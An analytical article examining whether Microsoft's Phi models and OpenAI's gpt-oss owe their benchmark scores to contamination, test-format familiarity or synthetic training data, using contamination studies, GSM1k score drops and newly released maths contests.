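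They repeated this with several thresholds. The strictest definition of a match removed 42,500 exercises (about 5%), and the loosest removed 354,000 (about 40%). For each threshold, they also divided the HumanEval problems into those that had a match among the original exercises and those that didn't. The StarCoder figures are for the version with the helpful prompt.

| Definition of a match | HumanEval problems | Phi-1 | Phi-1 retrained without the matches | StarCoder |
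|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 71 with a match | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| Strictest | 93 without a match | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| Strictest | All 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |
| Loosest | 116 with a match | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
| Loosest | 48 without a match | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |
| Loosest | All 164 | 50.6% | 45.1% | 41.5% |

"Textbooks Are All You Need" concludes that contamination, even loosely defined, does not explain phi-1's performance. It reports that the model still beat StarCoder when retrained without 40% of its exercises.

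I think the split between the two groups of problems matters more than the totals.

Phi-1 solved 83 of the 164 problems and StarCoder solved 68. Under the loosest definition of a match, phi-1 solved 16 more than StarCoder among the problems with a match and one fewer among the rest. Under the strictest definition, it solved 17 more and two fewer. Its whole lead therefore came from problems that resembled its exercises. Under the loosest definition, the retrained model still led by six problems, or 3.6 points. A score on 164 questions has a standard error of about 4 points, so that lead could easily be due to chance.

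This doesn't mean that phi-1 had memorised answers. After the researchers removed the matching exercises, the model still solved 61 of the 116 problems those exercises had matched, down from 69. The matched problems are probably also more ordinary, since StarCoder did better on them too. On the 48 problems without a match, phi-1 roughly tied with a model 12 times its size, a very good result for its compute.

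The experiment couldn't remove the exercises' layout. In every remaining exercise, the model still had to write code from a function name and a description, as in HumanEval. Familiarity with that format could help phi-1 on all 164 problems, including the ones that didn't otherwise resemble any of its exercises.

### Fifty new problems

Gunasekar and colleagues also had a separate team write 50 new problems. The team had no access to the exercises or the finished model, and was told to invent tasks unlikely to appear in real code or as coding exercises. One problem was to write a function that sorts two lists, joins them, squares every other entry, drops the small values and removes duplicates. GPT-4 graded each solution from 0 to 10, so a nearly correct program could get partial credit.

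| Model | Parameters | HumanEval | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 51% | 52% |
| Phi-1-small | 350 million | 45% | 45% |
| Phi-1-base | 1.3 billion | 29% | 37% |
| StarCoder | 15.5 billion | 34% | 51% |
| CodeGen-Mono | 16.1 billion | 29% | 38% |
| Replit | 2.7 billion | 22% | 37% |

On the new problems, phi-1's lead over StarCoder fell to one point, from 17 on HumanEval, and phi-1-small went from 11 points ahead of StarCoder to six behind. These figures don't support the claim in "Textbooks Are All You Need" that the new problems produced the same ranking as HumanEval and that phi-1 again scored significantly higher than StarCoder.

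Some of that change may come from the grading. HumanEval gives no credit for a program that fails a test, while GPT-4 could give StarCoder partial credit for programs that were almost right. Comparing phi-1 with phi-1-base is more informative because the two differ only in the exercises. The exercises added 15 points on the new problems, compared with 22 on HumanEval, so most of the benefit carried over to unfamiliar tasks. This gain is good evidence against memorisation, but because the new problems use HumanEval's layout, it could reflect either broader skill or familiarity with the format.

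Gunasekar and colleagues also present examples in which the exercises seem to have helped with tasks unlike the exercises themselves. Phi-1 could write a simple program with Pygame, a library for making games, even though the exercises hardly used such libraries. Phi-1-base called the right functions but lost track of the task. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning helped the model reorganise what it had learned in pretraining. It may also have taught the model to treat a description as an instruction to carry out. Either would be a real improvement for a user, but a few chosen examples can't show how common such improvements were.

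Phi-1 worked only in Python, knew few of the less common libraries, and did substantially worse when a prompt contained grammatical mistakes. The researchers attribute this last weakness to the training data, which was more uniform in style than ordinary web pages, where such mistakes are common.

### Phi-1.5 and the two models built for comparison

Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) applied the same approach to common sense and general knowledge in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, which introduced phi-1.5. They kept phi-1's architecture and its 7 billion tokens of training data, and added about 20 billion tokens of new textbook-style text. They generated the new text from 20,000 chosen topics in areas such as science, daily activities and theory of mind (understanding what other people think and feel). Including samples of web text in the prompts made the results more varied. Phi-1's 6 billion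 tokens of filtered code were the only part of phi-1.5's training data that a language model hadn't written.

They also trained two models to find out how much ordinary web data was worth. All three have 1.3 billion parameters.

| Model | Approximate training mixture | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5-web-only | 80% filtered web text, 20% filtered code | Not reported |
| Phi-1.5-web | 40% filtered web text, 20% phi-1's code data, 40% new synthetic text | 300 billion |
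| Phi-1.5 | 80% new synthetic text, 20% phi-1's data | 150 billion |

Web-only was a respectable baseline. Its web text was filtered from the full collection used to train Falcon-RW-1.3B, a model of the same size. Web-only beat Falcon-RW on eight of the twelve benchmarks that Li and colleagues report for both, including ARC-Challenge (32.9% against 28.2%), and was slightly behind on two.

Adding the synthetic text produced much larger gains on most tests. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell which of two things an ambiguous word refers to, SIQA covers social situations, PIQA covers everyday physical tasks, and OpenBookQA covers elementary science. The last column gives scores for Llama 2 7B, a general model from Meta with over five times as many parameters as phi-1.5.

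| Benchmark | Web-only | Web plus synthetic | Change | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 60.4% | 74.0% | +13.6 | 73.4% | 69.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 32.9% | 44.9% | +12.0 | 44.4% | 43.4% |
| SIQA | 41.4% | 53.0% | +11.6 | 52.6% | 48.0% |
| BoolQ | 63.2% | 72.8% | +9.6 | 75.8% | 77.9% |
| ARC-Easy | 66.6% | 76.1% | +9.5 | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 27.4% | 36.0% | +8.6 | 37.2% | 31.4% |
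| MMLU | 30.9% | 37.9% | +7.0 | 37.6% | 45.3% |
| PIQA | 74.3% | 77.0% | +2.7 | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| HellaSwag | 47.8% | 48.4% | +0.6 | 47.6% | 57.1% |
| HumanEval | 17.2% | 41.4% | +24.2 | 34.1% | 12.8% |
| MBPP | 27.3% | 43.5% | +16.2 | 37.7% | 20.8% |
| GSM8K | Under 3% | 44.6% | Over +41 | 40.2% | 14.6% |

The phi models answered GSM8K "via coding", meaning they wrote a short program that the evaluator ran, so Python did the arithmetic. The models still had to turn a story into the right sequence of steps, but phi-1's exercises train a similar skill, since they ask for a short function that matches an English description. Li and colleagues don't label the other models' scores this way, so the comparison with Llama 2 may involve two different ways of answering.

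### Why HellaSwag barely moved

If the synthetic text had given the model a better general grasp of everyday life, we would expect its HellaSwag score to rise along with its WinoGrande and SIQA scores, because HellaSwag uses everyday descriptions. The HellaSwag score had room to rise, since Llama 2 7B scored about nine points higher.

Li and colleagues suggest that HellaSwag arguably relies more on "memorized knowledge" than on reasoning. This fits the MMLU results, where the phi models also remained well behind Llama 2. A model with 1.3 billion parameters may have too little room for the many small facts these tests require. The suggestion also fits experiments by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, in which HellaSwag loss fell almost in step with web-text loss while ARC-Easy loss followed a very different curve. The broad familiarity with ordinary writing that web text provides seems to help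 models on HellaSwag.

The textbooks' topics may also have suited some benchmarks better than others. Science lessons should help with ARC and OpenBookQA, and lessons on theory of mind should help with SIQA. But the textbooks also covered daily activities, which are HellaSwag's subject, so matching topics can't be the whole explanation.

Two effects may also have cancelled out. Web text made up half as large a share of phi-1.5-web's training as it did of web-only's, which might have lowered phi-1.5-web's HellaSwag score by about as much as the textbooks raised it. Phi-1.5 scored 47.6% with no web pages in its training data, so it must have learned a good deal of what HellaSwag tests from the textbooks.

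Eleven of the twelve scores rose by more than two points, on benchmarks from different developers, which is evidence against preparation for one particular test. Familiarity with lettered answer options also can't explain most of the gains, because the evaluation program that Li and colleagues used for the common-sense tests normally scores ARC in cloze form. The model might still have benefited from practice with questions followed by answers, since the generated textbooks contained many exercises. Most likely, phi-1.5 became better at the kind of short, clearly stated problems that textbooks and benchmarks share, and gained much less of the broad knowledge that comes from reading the web.

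### What else differed between the models

The comparison between phi-1.5-web-only and phi-1.5-web is the best experiment in the phi-1.5 report, but the two models differ in more than the style of their training text.

The gains could come from learning from a stronger model rather than from the textbook style. GPT-3.5 wrote phi-1's synthetic data, and Li and colleagues don't name the model that wrote the new 20 billion tokens. That model was very probably far more capable than one with 1.3 billion parameters, and training on its text transferred some of that capability. Separating these two explanations would require the same teacher model to write in several styles, as larger studies later did.

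Phi-1's code data is a more specific problem. Phi-1.5-web-only trained on filtered code, while phi-1.5-web trained on the data built for phi-1, including its generated Python textbooks. The report doesn't list phi-1's coding exercises separately, but if that data included them, phi-1.5-web had trained on problems in HumanEval's format. Training on those exercises had already raised phi-1's HumanEval score by more than 20 points. The increases on HumanEval and MBPP are therefore weak evidence about the new common-sense textbooks, as is the increase on GSM8K, which the model answered by writing code.

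The amount of training may also have differed, since Li and colleagues don't report it for web-only. This probably matters less, because phi-1.5 trained on half as many tokens as phi-1.5-web and had nearly the same scores on the common-sense tests. The reported proportions imply that both models saw about 120 billion tokens of the new synthetic text, so the extra training of phi-1.5-web consisted of about 120 billion tokens of web text and 30 billion of code. The extra training changed scores on WinoGrande, ARC and SIQA by less than one point. The clearest improvements were on coding and GSM8K, and the extra code may have caused them.

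The WinoGrande, ARC and SIQA results are therefore the strongest evidence that the new synthetic text itself helped, though only one model was trained on each mixture.

### The dispute over phi-1.5

The phi-1.5 report contains no contamination study like the one for phi-1, and Microsoft did not publish the training data. Soon after the release, the AI researcher Susan Zhang posted examples on X that made her suspect the model had trained on benchmark questions and memorised them. Ahead of AI's newsletter article *LLM Business and Busyness* reports that, in her examples, phi-1.5 answered maths questions perfectly when they were formatted like the benchmark's, but made things up when the formatting changed slightly.

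Her examples show that the model was fragile, but memorised test questions are only one possible cause. A model that has practised on thousands of generated exercises with the same layout might also fail when the layout changes, even if it has never seen the test. Phi-1 already had this kind of weakness with ungrammatical prompts. The better check is to keep the format and change the questions, as Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, later did by commissioning new problems in the style of GSM8K. (The Zhang here is Hugh Zhang.)

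The developers responded publicly to Susan Zhang's accusation, but nobody outside Microsoft had the training data to search for test questions. The measured score also depended on the evaluation. In *Evaluating phi-1.5 on GSM8K*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user called hacky tried to reproduce the reported 40.2% with a standard evaluation program and got 30.55%. The user had to modify the program to make it work, so the lower figure isn't a reliable correction.

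A Microsoft employee replied that internal dependencies prevented the company from sharing the full evaluation, and posted part of the code. The code looks for the model's answer after a label for a teaching assistant, a dialogue format that also appears in the phi-1 paper. It then loads several common Python libraries, runs the model's program and compares the result with the correct number. Loading the libraries kept many answers from failing because of a missing import statement. These choices are reasonable for testing what a model can do, but they favour a model whose developers know which format suits it.

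The machine-learning researcher Pratyush Maini was concerned that, even without leaked questions, developers who know what the benchmarks cover can choose training topics to match, perhaps unintentionally. A model could then do well on tests it had supposedly not been prepared for. This would be what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task, and it requires no contamination. Li and colleagues write that building their dataset required "strategic topic selection, and a deep understanding of knowledge gaps", but they don't list the 20,000 topics or explain how they identified the gaps.

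Maini also questioned the claim that phi-1.5 could follow instructions without any instruction tuning. Li and colleagues tentatively attribute this ability to the "exercises and answers" in the generated textbooks. Ahead of AI similarly argues that because a language model wrote the data in response to instructions, training on it should pass on some ability to follow instructions. This makes phi-1.5 less comparable than it looks to ordinary base models such as Meta's OPT-1.3B, which is the same size but had no similar training.

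To test a subject the topics might have left out, Maini had GPT-4 write 120 questions about internet slang. He scored the answers by how many words and phrases they shared with a reference answer. Phi-1.5 scored 0.158, and a web-trained Falcon model of about the same size scored 0.228. The test was small and the scoring crude, and Microsoft warns in the model card that slang and informal English may cause errors. But the result illustrates his point, because phi-1.5 usually ranks above Falcon and did worse on a subject missing from the textbooks.

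### Whether anyone measured the loss

Neither Microsoft paper reports loss on web text, but Maini measured phi-1.5's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss in nats per token) separately on the sources that make up The Pile. Phi-1.5 did significantly worse than OPT-1.3B on all of them except GitHub and Stack Exchange, which includes Stack Overflow. Its average perplexity was 2.1 times OPT-1.3B's and 3.5 times Llama 2 7B's.

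A perplexity 2.1 times as high corresponds to a loss about 0.74 nats higher, since ln 2.1 ≈ 0.74. That is a large gap; in experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, training on C4 instead of FineWeb-Edu raised the loss on FineWeb-Edu by only about 0.4 nats. The 0.74 figure is approximate, because a few difficult kinds of text can dominate an average of perplexities, and The Pile isn't purely web text. OPT also had an advantage because its training data included parts of The Pile.

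Even so, the direction is hard to doubt. Phi-1.5 predicted ordinary text worse than OPT-1.3B but scored far higher on ARC-Challenge, 44.4% against 23.2%. It also scored higher on HellaSwag, 47.6% against 41.5%, although that had seemed to be the test the synthetic data didn't help with. Phi-1.5 therefore has a high score, like the invented Model B, and a high loss, like Model C. A residual calculated from its web-text loss would overstate how unusual its abilities were.

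The papers provide no such measurement for phi-1, phi-1.5-web-only or phi-1.5-web, so the separation between benchmark scores and loss is inferred from model size and compute. Measuring the loss of phi-1.5-web-only and phi-1.5-web on the same held-out web pages would be especially useful. The two models share a tokenizer and an architecture, and both trained on plenty of web text, so a similar loss would mean that the synthetic text had raised the scores without making the model noticeably better or worse at predicting web text.

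## Phi-2, phi-4 and gpt-oss: do the scores hold on new questions?

Nobody outside Microsoft could search phi-1.5's training data, so the dispute over its GSM8K score never produced a list of leaked questions. Testing on new questions makes such a search unnecessary, because a model can't have memorised the answers to questions that were written after its training data was collected or that were kept unpublished.

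The usual measure is

drop = score on the old questions − score on the new questions.

Skill and familiarity with the format raise both scores by about the same amount, so they cancel out in the drop between them. The drop reflects the benefit of having trained on the old questions or close imitations of them, along with any difference in difficulty and some random error. A drop of zero therefore doesn't prove that the whole score is skill, since a model trained on a million generated word problems will still benefit from that training on a new one. *SHELF* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of generated library records, makes the similar point that new test data protects against overlap with the training data but doesn't remove bias in the source it came from.

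### GSM1k, a test built to match GSM8K

Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, built GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new grade-school word problems that they kept private. The company paid people about $180,000 to write and check problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took a certain number of steps to solve, then wrote an original problem that took the same number. Other people solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers threw out the problems on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The researchers dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, because models tend to do worse with bigger numbers.

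A drop in score would mean little if the new problems were harder. People who hadn't written any of them tried to pick the one new problem out of five, and succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. GSM1k may therefore be slightly easier, which would make the measured drops slightly too small.

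Zhang and colleagues tested about 60 models. Before each question, they showed the model five worked examples from GSM8K's training set. They repeated the experiment with a second prompt, whose examples came from elsewhere and ended with a different answer phrase. The table gives the scores with the first prompt and the drops with both prompts. The labels 4k and 128k are the approximate numbers of tokens each version of phi-3 can process at once.

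| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop, first prompt | Drop, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Phi-1.5 | 32.4% | 27.4% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Phi-3-medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Phi-3-mini (4k) | 78.8% | 74.8% | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Phi-3-medium (4k) | 87.4% | 85.4% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Phi-3-mini (128k) | 75.7% | 74.6% | 1.1 | 3.5 |
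| Llama 2 70B | 55.2% | 54.4% | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | −1.2 | −0.8 |

Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop. At the other end, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 3.8 points higher on the new problems with the first prompt and about the same on both sets with the second prompt. The standard error of a drop is about two points for a model like phi-2, so a single three-point drop could easily be due to chance.

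Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model that Microsoft released in December 2023, scored about six points lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K. It still solved just over half of the new problems, so at most a small part of its GSM8K score came from having seen or imitated that test. Phi-2 was 1.4 points ahead of Llama 2 70B on GSM8K and 4.0 points behind it on GSM1k. GSM8K overstated phi-2's ability enough to reverse the order of the two models, but coming this close to a model with over 25 times as many parameters is still impressive.

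Phi-1.5 kept about 85% of its score. That is hard to square with the suspicion that it had mostly memorised answers.

Zhang and colleagues describe the Phi family as systematically overfit, meaning that its models consistently do better on the old questions than on new ones. With the first prompt, all six Phi models scored lower on the new questions, by 3.8 points on average. With the second, five of the six did, and the average drop was 2.3 points. The pattern is probably real for the two older models but much less clear for the phi-3 models, because the size of each drop depends heavily on the prompt.

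### Whether leaked questions explain the drops

If a model had trained on GSM8K's test questions, it should assign them a high probability. For each open model, Zhang and colleagues calculated

(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the xᵢ are the tokens of a test example and c is its length in characters. This is the model's loss per character on the benchmark's own text, with the sign reversed. A higher value means that the model predicts the text better.

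Models that predicted GSM8K well tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some test questions had leaked into some models' training data. The relationship is modest whether 0.36 is the rank correlation, as the researchers report in one place, or its square, as they report in others.

Several models don't fit that explanation. Mixtral 8x22B assigned GSM8K the lowest probability of all the models tested and its instruction-tuned version assigned the highest, but their scores dropped by similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.6 points. The Llemma models, whose public training data contains a few GSM8K problems, assigned the test a high probability but hardly dropped. Math-Shepherd, which was developed using generated feedback on individual solution steps, dropped by 7.2 points although it assigned GSM8K a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers can also overfit a benchmark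 by collecting similar training data, or by choosing the version of a model that scores best on it. Phi-2's drop alone doesn't show whether the cause was leaked questions or one of these practices.

The strongest models showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that these models had become good enough at arithmetic to solve either set than that their developers had been more careful about contamination. In the Mistral family, only the largest model showed no drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for just one model. Strong models also had less to gain from memorisation. GPT-4 solved 92% of the new problems, so knowing every GSM8K answer by heart could have raised its score by only about eight points.

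### How Microsoft trained phi-4

Microsoft released phi-4 in December 2024. It has 14 billion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, counting repeats. As Abdin, Eldan and colleagues explain in *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft created 50 broad types of synthetic data, totalling about 400 billion tokens. The final mixture was:

| Source | Share of training | Different tokens | Average passes |
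|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Code (real and synthetic) | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Academic papers, books and similar sources | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

Much of the synthetic text was based on human writing. In one method, a language model extracted chains of reasoning from books, scientific papers and code and turned them into questions and answers. Abdin and colleagues found that training on these pairs could be far more effective than training on the original text, as measured by academic and internal benchmarks. Those benchmarks also consist largely of questions and answers, so part of the advantage may come from training on text in the same format as the tests.

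Microsoft also collected tens of millions of existing problems with solutions from websites and datasets. These human-written questions helped substantially more than generated ones. Many had no reliable answer, so the researchers had a language model answer each question several times and kept the most common answer. They also removed questions where every answer agreed, because these were too easy, and questions where no two answers agreed.

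The researchers give two main reasons for using synthetic text. First, a generated solution to a maths problem usually proceeds in an order that a model can follow, while a human solution may open with the final answer, which a model can't work out in one step. Second, synthetic text resembles what users will ask the model to write. If a fact appears only in forum posts in the training data, the model may not produce it in a chat, so rewriting the fact in the style of a chat makes it easier to retrieve. This second benefit is a kind of format familiarity that is useful to anyone chatting with the model.

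Some of phi-4's later training was closer to test practice. After pretraining, the researchers trained the model to prefer the better of two continuations. About 133,000 of the 250,000 pairs in the first round came from general multiple-choice questions. That round raised phi-4's score on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, from 47.3% to 53.6%. Its score on MATH, which has no answer options, rose by only 3.4 points. But ArenaHard, a set of chat requests, showed a gain of nearly 10 points, so familiarity with answer options can't explain all the improvement.

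### What web text added

The experiments used to choose phi-4's data mixture show fairly directly what each kind of data is good for. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each, keeping a quarter of the data fixed and varying the rest. The table shows each alternative's difference from the final mixture, in percentage points.

| What filled the other three quarters | MMLU | MATH | GSM8K | TriviaQA | Average of eight benchmarks |
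|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | +3.3 | +4.0 | +2.1 | −3.0 | +0.8 |
| Synthetic text and rewritten web pages | +0.6 | +1.2 | +1.5 | −3.7 | +0.4 |
| Synthetic text and filtered web pages | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.7 | +6.9 | 0.0 |
| Equal parts of all three | −3.3 | −5.4 | −5.8 | +3.3 | −2.2 |

Only TriviaQA, the test of factual recall, clearly benefited from web pages. In a larger experiment, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on synthetic text scored 12.1 points higher than phi-3-medium on HumanEval and 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA. Replacing half of the synthetic text with rewritten web pages reduced the TriviaQA deficit to 7.7 points. The synthetic data for these models included sources that phi-3 hadn't used, so the comparison with phi-3 doesn't isolate the effect of removing web text.

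These results agree with the phi-1.5 experiments. Abdin and colleagues compared the mixtures by benchmark score rather than by loss. The mixture of synthetic text alone had the best average score, but it would very probably have had a worse loss on web text than the mixtures that included web pages.

The final choice also shows that the outcome depends strongly on which benchmarks developers look at. The researchers accepted an average score 0.8 points lower to improve the model's knowledge. If their eight benchmarks had not included TriviaQA, they would have had almost no reason to use web text.

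### How phi-4's developers looked for leaked questions

Abdin and colleagues compared the training data with 20 benchmarks. Their program rejected a training text if it shared a run of 13 words with a test question, unless the run was a common phrase such as "i only b ii only". It then counted the seven-word runs that the two texts shared, divided by the number of such runs in the shorter text, and rejected the training text if the result passed a threshold.

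One rejected example concerns a boat crew whose average weight rises by 1.8 kg when a man weighing 71 kg replaces one weighing 53 kg. The training problem asks for the number of oarsmen, while the test problem gives that number as ten and asks for the new man's weight. Memorising the training problem would therefore reveal the answer to the test problem.

The program flagged this pair because the sentences were nearly identical. It could have missed a version about office workers changing desks, and the researchers acknowledge that it misses rephrased questions. Newer methods compare meaning as well as wording. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes using a language model to judge whether suspicious examples in the data used after pretraining are related to test questions. This check removed only about 0.09% of the examples, but those examples matched 6% of the questions in the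 30 benchmarks.

### The November 2024 maths contests

Phi-4's developers had a better check for mathematics in the November 2024 papers of the AMC 10 and AMC 12, American school contests with 25 multiple-choice questions per paper. The papers became available on or after 6 November, when Microsoft had already collected all of phi-4's training data and the other tested models had come out. The four papers contain 78 different questions.

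Each of the 25 questions earns 6 points for a correct answer and 1.5 for a blank, so the maximum is 150. Someone guessing at random on every question would average 30. Phi-4 scored above 89, or about 15 correct answers if it left none blank. It beat every model of similar size in the comparison and several much larger ones. QwQ, an open model that writes long chains of reasoning, averaged 124.5, but it has more than twice as many parameters as phi-4 and used four times as many tokens.

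The researchers tested three final candidates, all of which scored above 89, and chose between them on other grounds before seeing the winner's AMC score. Every model often failed to put its final answer in a box as instructed, so the grading was lenient, and GPT-4o read each solution and picked out the answer.

This is strong evidence that phi-4 hadn't merely memorised the MATH benchmark, on which it scored 80.4%. The researchers had no matched set of older contests, so they couldn't measure a drop in score as GSM1k did. MATH also draws its problems from American contests, including the AMC, so the new AMC papers show that phi-4 can solve unseen problems of a similar kind. They don't show whether the same ability would help an engineer with a badly described problem that has no answer options.

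### Phi-4's high and low scores

Phi-4 did far better on some tests than on others. SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, such as to use a required format.

| Benchmark | Phi-4 (14B) | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.1 | 42.9 | 49.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH | 80.4 | 75.6 | 66.3 | 74.6 |
| MMLU | 84.8 | 79.9 | 86.3 | 88.1 |
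| SimpleQA | 3.0 | 5.4 | 20.9 | 39.4 |
| IFEval | 63.0 | 78.7 | 89.3 | 84.8 |

GPT-4o generated some of phi-4's training data, yet phi-4 beats it on GPQA and MATH. Abdin and colleagues argue that their method therefore does more than copy a teacher model. This is plausible, partly because a majority vote over several answers is often more accurate than a single answer. Phi-4's lead over Llama on MATH is less certain, because Meta reports a higher score, 77%, for the same Llama model. Abdin and colleagues suspect that their evaluation program's strict format requirements lowered Llama's score.

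They also defend the SimpleQA result. After pretraining, they trained phi-4 to admit when it didn't know something, and SimpleQA's score doesn't reward this. The score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, using a harmonic mean. A model that attempts everything and gets 6% right scores 6%. If it learns to decline 94% of the questions, and gets half of the rest right, its score is

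2 × 0.03 × 0.50 ÷ (0.03 + 0.50) ≈ 5.7%.

The second model gives far fewer false answers but scores slightly lower. Before this training, phi-4 had scored higher than Qwen's 5.4. The training can therefore explain why phi-4 now scores below Qwen, but not why it trails Llama by 18 points and GPT-4o by 36. Those two models are larger, so they can store more facts. Phi-4's data mixture probably contributed to the gap too, given how much web text helped on TriviaQA.

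The researchers say IFEval "reveals a real weakness" in following detailed instructions. They had concentrated on questions and reasoning, and little of their synthetic data taught the model this skill. They expected that adding more data that did would fix the problem.

Users argued over the same pattern in *I Don't Understand This Model*, a Hugging Face discussion. One user, phil111, complained that phi-4 did well on MMLU's subjects but poorly on films, music and sport. On phil111's private test of popular knowledge, phi-4 scored below Llama 3.2 3B, a model about a fifth of its size. Others replied that phi-4 worked very well for them, or that nobody should expect a small model to memorise election results from 1906. The private test is only anecdotal evidence, but its questions were about famous subjects, so the objection about obscure trivia doesn't apply to it. phil111 calls the problem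 overfitting, but "narrow training data" would describe it better, since phi-4's contest results held up on new questions.

### Later Phi models

Microsoft then trained phi-4 to reason at length before answering. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning it on more than 1.4 million prompts, with solutions written by OpenAI's o3-mini. For a second version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Microsoft added training on about 6,000 maths problems, rewarding correct answers.

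Their newest test was AIME 2025, which came out after they had finalised the training data. The AIME is the stage after the AMC in selecting the American maths olympiad team. Both versions did about as well on it as DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and scored over 50 points higher than phi-4. But each year's AIME has only 30 problems, and the researchers warn that even averages of five runs can differ by 5 to 10 points. They ran their own models at least 50 times to reduce this error.

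The results on planning tasks matter more here because the tasks are new as well as the questions. Abdin and colleagues tested the models on finding short routes between cities, satisfying sets of logical conditions and scheduling meetings. They hadn't deliberately trained the models for any of these, yet scores were 30 to 60 points higher than phi-4's. Phi-4-reasoning-plus also gained 22 points on IFEval. These gains are hard to explain as preparation for a particular benchmark. But the new models also write much longer answers than phi-4, and some of the improvement may come from working through problems at greater length.

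Microsoft ran these tests itself, as it did the tests behind its claims for Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, a March 2026 model that can also process images. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft open-sources multimodal reasoning model with 15B parameters* (2026) reports that Microsoft built it from Phi-4-reasoning and an existing image model. According to VentureBeat, Microsoft says the model matches or exceeds systems many times its size. That claim needs to be tested on new questions that somebody else writes and marks, as phi-2 was with GSM1k.

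### Does gpt-oss repeat the pattern?

In August 2025, OpenAI released two downloadable models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Sean Goedecke's *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5* argues that they resemble Microsoft's Phi models in more than their scores. Goedecke is a software engineer at GitHub, which Microsoft owns, but he writes that he has no inside knowledge.

Goedecke argues from the gpt-oss models' uneven abilities. They did very well on some benchmarks but badly on SimpleQA, and they seemed to know a lot about science but little about popular culture. Sébastien Bubeck, who had led the work on Phi, had left Microsoft for OpenAI in late 2024. Goedecke bets that Bubeck was involved and that OpenAI used heavily filtered or synthetic data. He suggests that OpenAI did so because it can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, and controlling every training document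 lets it leave out material that might cause a scandal. He predicted that the models would do much better on benchmarks than in practical use.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) confirms only parts of this.

| Question | What OpenAI disclosed | What Goedecke inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on science, technology, coding and general knowledge | Mostly synthetic or heavily filtered text |
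| Safety filtering | Removal of harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge | Safety was the main reason for a Phi-style recipe |
| Later training | Reinforcement learning similar to that used for o3, on coding, maths, science and other problems | Not discussed |

Even without synthetic data, the disclosed focus on technical subjects could produce weak knowledge of popular culture. We couldn't infer what data OpenAI used from Bubeck's move, even if he had worked on the models. Goedecke also oversimplifies the Phi recipe when he writes that the idea was to train exclusively on synthetic data. Filtered web pages made up 15% of phi-4's training, and books, papers and real code made up more.

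OpenAI's gpt-oss results allow a rough check for memorisation, because the models have a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, before AIME 2025 took place. OpenAI ran them at three levels of reasoning effort, and the results here are from runs without tools.

| Model and effort | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, low | 56.3% | 50.4% | 5.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium | 80.4% | 80.0% | 0.4 |
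| gpt-oss-120b, high | 95.8% | 92.5% | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 42.1% | 37.1% | 5.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 80.0% | 72.1% | 7.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 92.1% | 91.7% | 0.4 |

One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so most of the drops are less than two problems. The 2025 contest may also have been slightly harder. OpenAI doesn't give dates for the problems it used after pretraining, which leaves some room for doubt, but memorising the 2024 answers is unlikely to explain the models' ability, given scores above 90% on the 2025 contest.

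The same document gives some support to Goedecke's view that the models are narrow. OpenAI tested them on MMLU questions professionally translated into 14 languages. At high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b was 2.1 points behind OpenAI's o4-mini in Spanish, 8.4 behind in Yoruba and 9.0 behind in Swahili. The questions cover the same subjects in every language, so the larger gaps suggest that the model had seen less text in languages that are rarer online. A focus on technical text could explain the larger gaps, but so could the model's small size, since it uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token.

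Other results suggest that gpt-oss-120b is good at more than exams. OpenAI reports that it nearly matched o3 on HealthBench, a set of realistic conversations about health, and came close to o4-mini on coding and tool use. OpenAI made these measurements itself, on tests its developers knew about, so they don't establish how well the models perform in everyday work.

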